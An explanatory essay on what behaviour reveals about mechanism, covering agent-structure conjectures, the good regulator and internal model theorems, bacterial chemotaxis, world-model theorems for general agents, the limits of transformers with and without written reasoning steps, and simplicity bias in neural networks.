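The same rule can be easy to learn in one setting and impossible in another. Seven-month-old babies who have heard sequences such as "ledidi" and "wijeje" treat the new sequence "bapopo" as more familiar than "babapo", so they have noticed that the last two syllables match. Endress and Marc Hauser gave adults the same pattern in word classes, such as a noun followed by two verbs, and the adults could not learn it, even though they could tell nouns from verbs and learned such patterns with categories like animals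 and clothes. Adults also learn repetitions of vowels much better than repetitions of consonants, while rats learn both equally well.

This is good evidence against using one formal measure of simplicity for everything people learn. People may still prefer whatever is simple in terms of their own mental primitives, and Endress recommends building measures of complexity from these. A psychologist must then choose a language again, but if the mind has a fixed set of basic operations, there is a fact about which language is right. The psychologist needs independent evidence of what those operations are. Otherwise, anyone could call symmetry a primitive because people find it easy, and then use that label to explain why they find it easy.

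A similar approach can give simplicity a factual basis when the question is what a system contains. Evolution, training and engineering build mechanisms from the parts and operations available to them, and an investigator who knows these can estimate which mechanisms they tend to produce. A button from 1950 almost certainly worked a plain switch. In many new cars, the button that opens a window sends a message to a computer, which then runs the motor, because a shared data cable requires much less wiring. Someone who knew this would expect a new car's window button to work through a computer, even though a plain switch is simpler.

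## Does goal-directed competence require a particular internal structure?

An investigator who knows how people or evolution built a system can use that knowledge to guess its mechanism. Without that knowledge, an investigator could still infer the mechanism if the system's behaviour is so demanding that only one kind of mechanism could produce it. For example, a robot that can find its way out of any building seems to need a goal, some record of how its actions change its surroundings, and a way to search for actions that lead to the goal.

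In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, conjectured that if a program behaves like an agent, there is an agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention. Such an architecture might consist of a world model, a goal and a search over possible outputs. Garrabrant doubted that anyone could define the terms so that the claim was both true and interesting.

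Garrabrant does not count a lookup table of excellent chess moves as a direct counterexample to the conjecture, even though it neither predicts nor searches. Someone has to fill in the table, and perhaps the only way to find the right entries is to search for them with an agent-like architecture. He treats a program that prints every possible table the same way. That program is short and contains no agent, but picking out the one good table from its output may require one.

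These extra clauses protect the conjecture, but they make it a poor guide to what is inside a system, since the agent may be a programmer who built the system long ago. They may also make the conjecture too easy to satisfy. A Sphex wasp leaves its prey at the entrance to its burrow while it checks inside. If someone moves the prey, the wasp drags it back and checks again, and may repeat this many times. The wasp follows a fixed routine, but Garrabrant wanted his notion of an agent-like architecture to include evolution, which produced the routine. If almost any process that gathers information counts as a search, the conjecture means little more than that good behaviour does not arise by luck.

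### Steering distant parts of the world

John Wentworth, who works on the same theory, described a version that concerns only the system itself. It conjectures that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of their possible states very probably contains a world model and a search process. The probability approaches 1 as the system becomes larger or more powerful. Each must be a distinct part that exchanges information with the rest of the system only through a narrow interface. The search process, for instance, takes in a problem and outputs a plan. For Wentworth, showing that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts is not enough.

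Readers of his proposal objected that simple things also steer the world. A virus can steer millions of people into coughing, but it has no world model and makes no plans. A programmer who discovers a flaw in an operating system can write a short script that waits a day and then takes over computers around the world. The usual reply is that neither is robust. Once people become immune or a company fixes the flaw, the same virus or script stops working, whereas an agent with a world model could look for another way in. A virus that evolves is a harder case, because it can keep up with vaccines. It is difficult to say whether natural selection has a world model, or where that model would be.

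Another objection is that the parts need not be separate. A program could generate a few rough world models that fit its data, adjust its plan slightly to do better in them, discard them and repeat. After enough rounds, it could reach the same plan as an agent that first settles on its best world model and then searches. An investigator would never find a lasting world model in its memory. This program would probably need more computation, so the conjecture might still hold for systems under pressure to be efficient.

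In *Agent structure problem*, Alex Altair's research group, Dovetail, conjectures that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. Because the claim is probabilistic, it depends on how we assign probabilities to systems. Enormous lookup tables will almost never turn up if we draw short programs at random, but they may be common among programs that someone wrote to fool us.

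Dovetail hopes that a true version of the conjecture would let engineers estimate how agent-like a system is from its performance alone. According to *Behavior versus structure*, structure matters because a system that behaves well on some inputs may not do so on others, whereas an agent-like structure would make the good behaviour carry over. If the conjecture is false, reliable systems could exist without this structure, and Dovetail thinks they would be less dangerous. That conclusion seems unjustified, because a system that reliably reaches a harmful outcome in many environments does harm whatever its structure.

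### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In their setting, a system is in some state S, a regulator responds with an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. Regulation is good if Z has low entropy, meaning that the outcome varies little. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states the theorem, the simplest of the regulators that minimise this entropy follow a fixed rule R = h(S), with one action for each state.

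Suppose a regulator turns on a heater only some of the time in a certain state, and this choice affects the room's temperature. The room ends up warm 80 per cent of the time and cool 20 per cent, so the entropy of the outcome is 0.72 bits. If always turning on the heater in that state makes the room warm 90 per cent of the time, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. The best regulator therefore never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state. It could mix actions that lead to the same outcome, but that would be needlessly complex.

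Conant and Ashby interpreted the rule h as a model of the system. Critics, including Wentworth, have pointed out how little the theorem requires. Suppose a room stays at 15 degrees in any weather as long as the window is shut. The best regulator always shuts the window. This constant rule satisfies the theorem, even though the regulator's action contains no information about the weather. The regulator also receives the state directly, so it doesn't have to remember or predict anything. And since entropy measures only variation, a room that is always at 5 degrees counts as perfectly regulated.

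The slogan has nevertheless spread in a stronger form. In *An Internal Model Principle For Robots*, Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues (2024) say Conant and Ashby showed that an effective regulator needs an isomorphic copy of the system, one that preserves every distinction between states. The theorem doesn't show this, because h can assign the same action to many states.

Weinstein and colleagues' own theorem concerns prediction. They call a robot "surpriseless" if its internal state always determines its current sensor reading. For example, a robot might move one room forward on command around a ring of four rooms, only one of which has a lamp. To be surpriseless, it has to keep track of its number of moves modulo 4, like the counter that reports multiples of four in Moore's setting. It could also keep a complete log of its commands, which is surpriseless in any environment because no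 two histories share a state. A surpriseless robot must therefore make certain distinctions, but it can make them in different ways.

### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a more informative result. Suppose a car's speed differs from its target by y. A hill slows the car at a rate d, and the engine adds a push m, so that

dy/dt = m − d.

If the controller sets m = −2y, the car settles where −2y = d. On a hill with d = 4, it stays 2 km/h too slow until the hill ends. An integrator, which adds up past errors, removes this error. Suppose z changes at the rate −y and the controller sets m = z − 2y. Then z stops changing only when y is zero, at which point z equals d, or 4. Because z stays constant when the error is zero, the integrator can reproduce any constant disturbance, which is why engineers call it an internal model. To cancel a disturbance that varies as a sine wave,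 the controller would need an oscillator of the same frequency.

The internal model principle generalises this example. If a system adapts to every disturbance of some class, it must contain a subsystem that can generate those disturbances. Sontag's *Adaptation Implies Internal Model* describes the principle as a template for many theorems, each with its own assumptions. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the best-known one in the 1970s, for linear systems divided into a controller and the "plant" it controls. They assumed that the controller still works when the plant changes in arbitrary ways. Some such condition is necessary, because a system that always outputs zero adapts perfectly to every disturbance without containing a model.

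Sontag drops the division into two parts and the demand for robustness. He assumes instead that the output reacts to sudden changes in the input, along with some technical conditions. The internal model in his theorem may appear only after a change of coordinates, so it need not be a component that anyone could point to. Suppose the car has no integrator, but has a slope sensor whose reading s lags behind the hill:

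ds/dt = d − s,  m = s − 2y.

The car slows when the hill begins and returns to its target speed as the sensor catches up. Nothing in the car was designed to add up past errors, but when we add the equations for y and s, the hill term cancels and y + s changes at the rate −2y. So the sum integrates the error and satisfies Sontag's definition.

Weakening the engine shows which design the car has. If the engine delivers only 90 per cent of the push, the car with the slope sensor stays 0.22 km/h too slow on the same hill. The car with the integrator returns exactly to its target, because z keeps rising until it reaches 4.44. Adaptation is evidence for the integrator only if it survives changes to the parts, since both designs can adapt under a single set of conditions.

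### Bacterial chemotaxis

Biologists used this kind of reasoning on *E. coli*, which swims towards nutrients by alternating straight runs with tumbles that point it in a new direction. When the concentration of an attractant suddenly rises, the bacteria tumble less, but within minutes they return to their earlier rate even though the attractant remains. In 1999 Uri Alon and colleagues reported that this return stayed nearly exact when they varied the amount of one enzyme in the signalling system from about half to about fifty times the normal level, though the baseline tumbling rate and the time the bacteria took to return to it both changed considerably.

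Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues inferred in 2000 that the bacteria use integral feedback. They worked with a model by Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler in which one enzyme attaches methyl groups to the receptors and another removes them. More methyl groups make the receptors more active. Suppose the first enzyme attaches 10 groups per second, and the second removes 2 per second for each unit of receptor activity A. The total number of groups, M, then changes at the rate

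dM/dt = 10 − 2A,

which is zero only when A = 5. If an attractant cuts the activity to 1, the receptors gain 8 groups per second at first, and the activity rises until it is back at 5. Doubling the first enzyme moves the baseline to 10, but the return to that baseline is still exact. This matches what Alon and colleagues observed.

The inference requires the bacteria to return exactly to their baseline, even when their parts change. If evolution had tuned the parts to one particular balance, as in the car with the slope sensor, adaptation would not show a robust integrator. The model also assumes that the first enzyme works at a constant rate, whatever the attractant and the number of methyl groups, and that the second acts only on active receptors. If the first enzyme slowed down as methyl groups accumulated, the bacteria would settle at a lower baseline when there was more attractant. Real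 bacteria return only approximately to their baseline, so the assumptions can't hold perfectly.

Yi and colleagues could draw on earlier biochemical research that had identified both enzymes. Behaviour alone would have left more possibilities. In another model of adaptation in *E. coli*, based on how the attractant binds to receptors, Sontag finds that the total receptor concentration acts as the integrator. He also notes that robustness in Francis and Wonham's sense would be hard to test in a cell, because adaptation would have to persist despite arbitrary direct connections between the attractant and the motors.

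An integrator of this kind is a very limited model. It can represent a constant background, but not where the nutrients are or what would happen if the bacterium turned left.

### World models in capable agents

AI researchers have long disagreed about whether an agent needs to predict the effects of its actions. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent machine can just react to what it senses. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem against this view. Researchers use "world model" for many things, from simulators to video generators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. Richens and colleagues mean an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), each of which is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.

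The environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent always acts in the same way given the same history and goal. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so if δ = 0.1, it is at least 90 per cent of the best possible.

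To recover the probabilities, an investigator offers the agent either-or goals. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70 per cent of attempts. A robot must try it ten times, and it can win in two ways: by turning left at the start if the door then opens at most r times, or by turning right at the start if the door opens more than r times. These are its chances of winning:

| r | If it turns left | If it turns right | Best first move |
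|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | left |

The investigator doesn't have to watch the door, only find out which way the robot would turn for each r. If an optimal robot switches from right to left at r = 7, the probability must be between about 0.645 and 0.742. With 100 attempts and a switch at 70, it must be between about 0.694 and 0.704.

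An imperfect agent may switch in slightly the wrong place, but not too far from the right one without failing too often. For a transition with true probability P, the theorem bounds the error of the estimate by

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the sticky door, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.068. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, so that δ = 0.5, the bound rises to 0.092. Greater depth lowers the bound, so even an agent that usually fails must contain accurate information if it achieves a fixed fraction of the best possible success rate on long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. If P is 0.001, the bound with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.0047, nearly five times P, so the agent may have learned almost nothing about such an event.

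Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the procedure on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a small average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The result does not extend to short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only the next state. An agent that must get through one of two doors in a single attempt needs to know only which is more likely to open, so it would make the same choice whether the chances were 90 and 80 per cent or 2 and 1 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect short-sighted agent's choices give no useful bounds on any single transition probability.

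### Randomness and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. The limit is needed because one branch of each either-or goal succeeds exactly when the other fails, so a robot that tosses a coin to choose its first turn succeeds half the time whatever the door does. That is always at least half the best possible rate, so the robot meets the standard for δ = 0.5 without any information about the door. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough to recover the probabilities from a deterministic agent, and that the error then falls faster as depth increases.

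*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi 2026) requires the agent to do well only on average over a set of test goals. If one branch of a goal succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, an agent that chooses the wrong branch loses three quarters of the best possible success rate. An agent that loses only 7.5 per cent of that rate therefore chooses the wrong branch at most 10 per cent of the time. A small average loss likewise limits the errors across all the tests, so the procedure still recovers approximate probabilities.

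Cifuentes and Nayebi reach apparently opposite conclusions about agents that cannot see the state of the world. Cifuentes proves that the transition probabilities can still be recovered, even if every state looks the same to the agent. For example, a blindfolded robot with no time limit can wander at random until it reaches the door, and try it as often as necessary. Only its first turn requires knowledge, and a competent robot must get that right. The robot may achieve its goal without ever finding out that it has. If it were penalised for taking too long, wandering would no longer be the best strategy, and Cifuentes notes that the result might fail.

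Nayebi points out that different hidden processes can give an agent exactly the same observations, so good performance does not generally reveal which process produced them. The two results are compatible because Cifuentes defines goals in terms of the true states, as if someone else checked whether the door had opened. Cifuentes acknowledges that if success depended only on what the robot observed, and everything looked the same to it, the robot could be optimal without knowing anything about the door. Nayebi's setting is more realistic for agents that act on their own observations.

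Nayebi proves that these agents need memory. Suppose two corridors end in identical doors, one of which is usually locked. As with Moore's machines, a robot that bets well on whether the door in front of it will open must be in different internal states depending on which corridor it came down. Nayebi adds that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

### Whether the world model is a part of the agent

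Richens and colleagues recover the world model from the agent's policy, its choice of action for every history and goal, and not from its internal activity. Any system with the same policy would therefore yield the same model. For example, a table with eleven rows could list "right" for r from 0 to 6 and "left" for r from 7 to 10. The table does not contain the number 0.7 or make any predictions, but an investigator would recover the same range of probabilities from it as from a robot that made the same choices by imagining each attempt. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem does not show that an agent uses the model to plan.

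The objection is right that the theorem does not establish the kind of internal part that Wentworth's conjecture describes, but the theorem does show that the policy contains the information. Unlike the flexible maps that can find any algorithm in almost any neural network, the recovery procedure can't supply the information, because it is the same for all agents and environments and gets information about the door only from the agent's choices. Whoever filled in the eleven rows must also have had this information or been extraordinarily lucky. The theorem thus supports something like Garrabrant's conjecture, with knowledge of the environment in place of an agent-like architecture.

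The number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a table could handle all of them only at small depths. But the proof uses only a small set of either-or goals for each transition, and a small table can handle those. Mechanisms more compact than a table could handle many other goals without a separate world model. For instance, a neural network might store what it has learned about the door several times, once for each kind of goal, much as a network can learn the two halves of a symmetrical face separately. Altering one copy would then change only some of the plans that involve the door.

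*What Capable Agents Must Know* proves that, under certain minimality assumptions, two agents with almost no loss on the same tasks must make the same distinctions, up to an invertible recoding. In a blog post with the same title, Nayebi suspects that competent agents will converge on a universal architecture. The proof is evidence that the two agents contain the same information, but it is much weaker evidence that they share an architecture, because Anderson's picture and propositional models of mental rotation were also related by an invertible code.

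### Predicting behaviour in new settings

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out, under generous assumptions, how far an agent's inferred beliefs can be used to predict what it will do in unfamiliar circumstances. They assume that the agent chooses whatever its world model predicts will best achieve its goal, and that observers know this goal, which could not be inferred from behaviour without further assumptions. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where it was observed.

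Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Two patients in five have good blood pressure. Treatment A works for half of these patients and treatment B for all of them. Among the other patients, each treatment works for a third. The AI now moves to a clinic where everyone takes a second drug that guarantees good blood pressure. The records don't show how the patients who previously had poor blood pressure will respond to A or B once they take this drug. The AI could believe either of the following:

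| | Treatment A works for | Treatment B works for |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief 1:** patients who had poor blood pressure | none | two thirds |
| Everyone in the new clinic | 20% | 80% |
| **Belief 2:** patients who had poor blood pressure | all | none |
| Everyone in the new clinic | 80% | 40% |

Both beliefs fit everything the AI has done and seen, but the first leads it to choose B and the second to choose A. The observers can conclude only that its estimate of B's advantage lies between −40 and +80 percentage points.

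Sometimes they can rule out a decision. Suppose good blood pressure were more common among the original patients, and the treatments worked as well for them as before. If a proportion q had good blood pressure, B would work for at least q of the patients in the new clinic. A would work for at most q/2 + (1 − q), even if it worked for everyone whose response was unknown. When q is greater than two thirds, the lower limit for B exceeds the upper limit for A, so the AI would certainly choose B. In general, the more often the observers have seen the conditions of the new environment, the more they can predict. Watching the AI in several environments narrows the range further.

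The world-model theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't remove this uncertainty, because it concerns an agent that pursues new goals in the same environment, and the second drug changes the environment. Richens and colleagues point out that transition probabilities do not generally determine how two features of the same state, such as blood pressure and recovery, affect each other. An agent can be perfect at every goal without knowing how these features affect each other, but it may need to know when something outside its control changes one of them. Richens and Everitt had shown in 2024 that an agent that adapts well to enough such changes must have learned a causal model of its environment.

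The observers in Bellot and colleagues' example know what the second drug does. Suppose instead that a new hospital tells the AI only that its patients differ in some way from those the AI has treated before. Bellot and colleagues prove that observers then can't rule out any decision, however long they have watched the AI. Its choice would depend on how it interpreted the warning, and its record in the old hospital contains no evidence about that.

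## What does knowing the architecture tell us about behaviour?

People often know a system's architecture before they know its mechanism. A company may announce that its new model is a transformer, and biologists knew that brains consist of nerve cells long before they could trace how those cells store a memory. But if an architecture can emulate every Turing machine, it can support a mechanism for every computable behaviour. Someone who learns that a sealed box contains an ordinary computer can't tell whether it plays chess or calculates wages. They can rule out only what no program could do, or what would take more time or memory than the box has.

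### Arguments from the name of an architecture

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text, reads the longer text and picks another. This describes the form of the model's output and the first stage of its training, but leaves open how the model chooses each token. A model that reliably completes sums of two ten-digit numbers must be adding in some way, because a table of all the answers would be far too large. The fact that language models predict the next token is therefore not enough to show that they cannot reason, although this is a popular argument.

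*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that a transformer can emulate any Turing machine if it can write as many tokens as it needs before answering. Next-token prediction could therefore, in principle, carry out any reasoning that a program can. To rule out reasoning, the argument needs a further premise, such as a limit on the number of tokens or evidence about what training produces. Some people may mean instead that the model does not really reason, however good its answers are. Like Block's view, this is a claim about what counts as reasoning, and no prediction about the answers follows from it.

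Even if a person's mind consists of parts with separate aims, it doesn't follow that the person will behave inconsistently. A company consists of people with separate aims too, yet it may pay its bills on time every month. We can predict more if we know what information can't pass between the parts. For example, surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. If a patient who has had this surgery sees a picture of a spoon only on the left, the image reaches only the right half of the brain, while the left half usually controls speech. The patient typically can't name the spoon but can pick it out by touch with the left hand.

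The claim that the mind works by association does not limit what behaviour to expect unless the theory also restricts the associations. Each rule of a Turing machine associates a state and a symbol with an action, so a system of associations can compute anything a program can, given enough memory. In a stricter theory, each stimulus has its own strength and the strengths add up. An animal that gets food after a light alone or a tone alone, but not after both together, should then respond most to the pair. Animals can learn to respond to each stimulus alone and not to the pair, so this theory is wrong. Theorists can rescue it by treating the pair as a third stimulus with a negative strength. But if they can add a stimulus for every combination, the theory no longer excludes any pattern of responses.

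According to another theory, the brain minimises the errors in its predictions. Critics have objected that, if this were true, people would shut themselves in a dark, silent room, where nothing unexpected happens. Defenders reply that people expect to eat and move about, so staying in the room would soon violate their predictions. Unless someone can specify these predictions without first looking at the behaviour, the theory is as consistent with staying in the room as with leaving it.

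### What a fixed number of layers excludes

For transformers, some restrictions are precise enough to prove theorems about. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Each layer works on all the tokens at once, so a longer input allows more parallel work but no more sequential steps. Computer scientists therefore compare transformers with logic circuits, which are networks of simple gates. The circuits they consider have a fixed number of layers, and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length n.

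Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved in the early 1980s that a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers cannot compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s in its input is odd, unless the number of gates grows faster than any power of n, the number of inputs. A layer of AND gates could check for each odd combination separately, but it would need 2ⁿ⁻¹ gates, which is 524,288 for 20 inputs and about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100. Extra layers reduce the number of gates needed, but not enough to escape this limit.

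Majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1, make parity easy. With some constant inputs added, a majority gate can check whether at least k of the inputs are 1. For four inputs, four such checks are enough:

| Number of 1s | At least 1? | Fewer than 2? | At least 3? | Fewer than 4? | Total "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |
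| 2 | yes | no | no | yes | 2 |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | no | 2 |

A final majority gate outputs 1 when three of the four answers are "yes", which happens exactly when the number of 1s is odd. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits with majority gates can solve in a fixed number of layers.

A transformer's precision, the number of bits it uses for each number, determines which kind of circuit limits it. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that with a constant number of bits, a transformer that answers immediately can do no more than the circuits without majority gates. If the number of bits grows in proportion to log n, the limit is TC⁰. Precision matters because attention computes averages. Flipping one of n symbols changes a plain average over them by only 1/n. In a common 16-bit format, numbers just above one half are about 0.0005 apart, so flipping one of ten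 thousand symbols may leave the computed average unchanged.

The type of attention matters too. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2020 proof by Michael Hahn that transformers with "hard" attention, which attends only to the highest-scoring positions, cannot compute parity. Transformers used in practice have "soft" attention, which spreads over many positions. Hahn's proof covers them only under extra assumptions about how smoothly the network responds to its input.

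Many other problems probably lie outside TC⁰. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and someone swaps pairs of cups n times. A machine with five states can follow the ball, but a transformer that answers immediately has the same number of stages however many swaps there are. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) lists simulating finite-state machines like this one among the tasks that such transformers probably cannot do for inputs of every length. Another is deciding whether a route exists between two places on a map of one-way streets.

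The "probably" is necessary because nobody has proved that TC⁰ excludes these problems. TC⁰ might even contain every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, though few experts believe it does. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* credits Lijie Chen and colleagues with the first limits on multi-layer transformers that do not depend on unproved assumptions of this kind. They studied tasks in which each answer determines what to look up next. A transformer with L layers can do L of these lookups on inputs of every length only if the size of its internal vectors, its number of attention heads or its precision grows substantially with the length of the input.

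All these theorems concern what happens as inputs get longer. A large enough transformer can do the task at any fixed length, so the theorems don't show that a given model will lose track of the ball after 20 swaps.

### Why written steps help

A transformer can easily follow the ball if it writes down the position after every swap. Each new position depends only on the previous one and the next swap, so every step is short, and the written text stores the result for later steps. People rely on intermediate steps similarly. Most of us can't tell at a glance whether a row of 60 pebbles contains an odd number of black ones, but we can go along the row, switching our answer between "even" and "odd" at each black pebble.

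The number of written steps determines how much they help. This table combines the results of Merrill and Sabharwal with later ones in the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta, for precision that grows with the logarithm of the total length:

| Written steps for an input of n symbols | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | still only problems in TC⁰ |
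| about n | anything a finite-state machine can, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| up to some power of n | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| unlimited | anything a Turing machine can |

To emulate a Turing machine, the transformer writes down the machine's new state, the symbol it prints and the direction its head moves at each step. The hard part is finding the symbol now under the head, since the transformer has no tape. It adds up all the earlier moves to work out where the head is, finds the last time the head was there, and looks up what the machine printed at that moment. For example, if the head has moved right, right and left, it is one square right of its starting point, where it last was after its first move.

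Merrill and Sabharwal needed a few idealisations for this construction. Each attention head divides its attention equally among the highest-scoring positions, no token can attend to itself, and the network uses a slightly more general form of normalisation than usual. Their upper limits on what transformers can compute do not depend on these details. More recently, Hongjian Jiang and colleagues proved that transformers with the usual soft attention can also emulate any Turing machine if given unlimited steps.

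Unlimited precision is a more awkward assumption, because real models use a fixed number of bits. Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved in 2021 that transformers with unlimited precision can emulate any Turing machine, but noted that transformers with fixed precision cannot. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* places the models it tested in this weaker class. But a laptop cannot emulate every Turing machine either, because its memory is fixed, so this limit alone tells us little about what a model can do in practice. Written steps also help at fixed precision. According to *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), Zhiyuan Li and colleagues showed that T steps are enough to simulate any logic circuit with T gates.

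The length of the text is often a more serious restriction. A real model can attend to perhaps 256,000 tokens at once. In Merrill and Sabharwal's analysis, the route-finding problem takes about n² written steps, so even ignoring constant factors, a map described in 1,000 symbols would need about a million steps. Storing text outside the model and retrieving it later could get around this limit.

These theorems complicate the argument about next-token prediction. Their strongest limits apply to a transformer that has to answer with its first token, and those limits no longer hold when a model predicts many tokens and uses them as input.

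The theorems also don't show why a particular model fails. OpenAI's Codex, an early programming model, became two to three times less likely to write a correct program with each extra string operation it had to chain together. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* presents this 2021 result as consistent with the limits on depth. But Codex may have learned the task badly, and the chains were short enough that it might have handled them with better weights.

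### Simple functions from random weights

Two architectures can represent the same functions and still tend to learn different ones. Consider functions that take seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and output 0 or 1. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, and each function assigns 0 or 1 to every combination, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, such functions.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output. The network can represent almost all Boolean functions of seven inputs. They set its weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

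Some functions appeared again and again, although ten billion samples would almost certainly contain no repeats if all the functions were equally likely. The frequencies fitted a curve on which the most common function turns up about once in 90 samples and the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely. Most of that range is an extrapolation, because nobody could take enough samples to see the rare functions. The result hardly changed when the researchers drew the weights from different distributions.

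The common functions were simple, in the sense that a standard compression method could shorten their lists of answers. "Always output 0" is an example, since its list is 128 zeros. Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this with an upper limit on the probability of a function f,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on the function. A complex function therefore cannot be common. The formula allows a simple function to be rare, however.

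In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether this bias explains why networks do well on examples they haven't seen. They used a network with ten hidden layers of 40 units and a tanh response curve, because they could weaken its bias by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no mistakes on them, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training examples perfectly, and a learner that picks one of these at random gets about half of the test answers right.

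Networks with the strong bias made far fewer test errors than those with the weak bias when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

The size of the bias matters because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. There are roughly 2ᴷ functions of complexity K. If each has a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel, and the network is about as likely to produce some function of complexity 100 as one of complexity 20. This is close to what Mingard and colleagues found for the strongly biased network. If the probability falls only as 2⁻⁰·⁹ᴷ, functions of complexity 100 are together 2⁸, or 256, times as likely as those of complexity 20. In the weakly biased network, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that the network mostly produced those.

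Fink's *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* shows how a similar bias can arise in a system with no weights. Suppose everyone is either happy or sad, your mood depends on Alice's and Bob's, and each of theirs depends on Carol's and Dan's. There are 16 possible rules for how one person's mood depends on two others, and we pick a rule at random for you, for Alice and for Bob. This gives 16³ = 4,096 arrangements, but there are only 16 ways your mood can depend on Carol's and Dan's.

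| How your mood depends on Carol and Dan | Arrangements | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| always happy | 680 | 17% |
| happy if either is happy | 216 | 5% |
| the same as Carol's | 168 | 4% |
| happy if exactly one of them is happy | 168 | 4% |

The bias arises because most pairs of rules for Alice and Bob lose information. Carol and Dan have four combinations of moods, and only 24 of the 256 pairs of rules keep all four distinct. If two combinations lead to the same moods in Alice and Bob, they must also lead to the same mood in you. This makes functions that give the same answer to most inputs more likely.

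Adding layers first strengthens the bias and then removes almost all the variety in what the machines compute. In Fink's *Why AI works* (2026), the probability that a machine with six inputs outputs "true" whatever its inputs is 6 per cent with 27 layers and 48 per cent with 243. Always outputting "false" is equally likely, so with 243 layers the output almost never depends on the inputs.

### Parity as a learning problem

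In Fink's machine, a function counts as simple if it gives the same answer for most inputs. The rule "happy if exactly one of them is happy" is parity for two inputs. It is exactly as likely as copying Carol, though most people would find copying simpler. With more inputs, parity still gives 0 and 1 equally often, so it is among the least likely functions.

A short program can compute parity, and the networks that Valle Pérez and colleagues studied can represent it. A ReLU network needs only seven hidden units to compute parity for seven inputs, by adding up the inputs and making its output zigzag between 0 and 1 as the total rises. But the researchers found that functions tended to be less common the more sensitive their output was to a change in one input. Parity is the extreme case, because changing any input always changes the output.

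Training may not find parity either. Suppose a light is on when an odd number of certain switches are up, but nobody knows which of 30 switches count. A guess that includes one switch too many predicts the light correctly for exactly half of the settings, no better than a guess that is entirely wrong. Ordinary training changes a network in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error, so it needs partly correct answers to do better than wrong ones.

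Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah made this precise in 2017. When the relevant inputs are a random subset of n and the examples are random, the part of the training signal that depends on the subset typically shrinks in proportion to 2^(−n/2). With 30 switches, it shrinks by a factor of about 30,000, so random variation between examples easily hides it. But a program that treats each example as an equation can solve for the subset, and 40 random examples are enough 99.9 per cent of the time.

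How hard parity is to learn depends on the task and the training. Neural networks can learn it when only a few of the digits affect the answer. Recurrent networks trained by He and colleagues also learned it, but after each digit they had to give the answer for the digits so far, which reduces the problem to combining the previous answer with one new digit. Someone who knows only that a system is a neural network therefore cannot conclude that it will fail at parity, but can expect it to fail if training presents all the digits at once and supplies only the final answer.

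### Predicting how a network will extend its data

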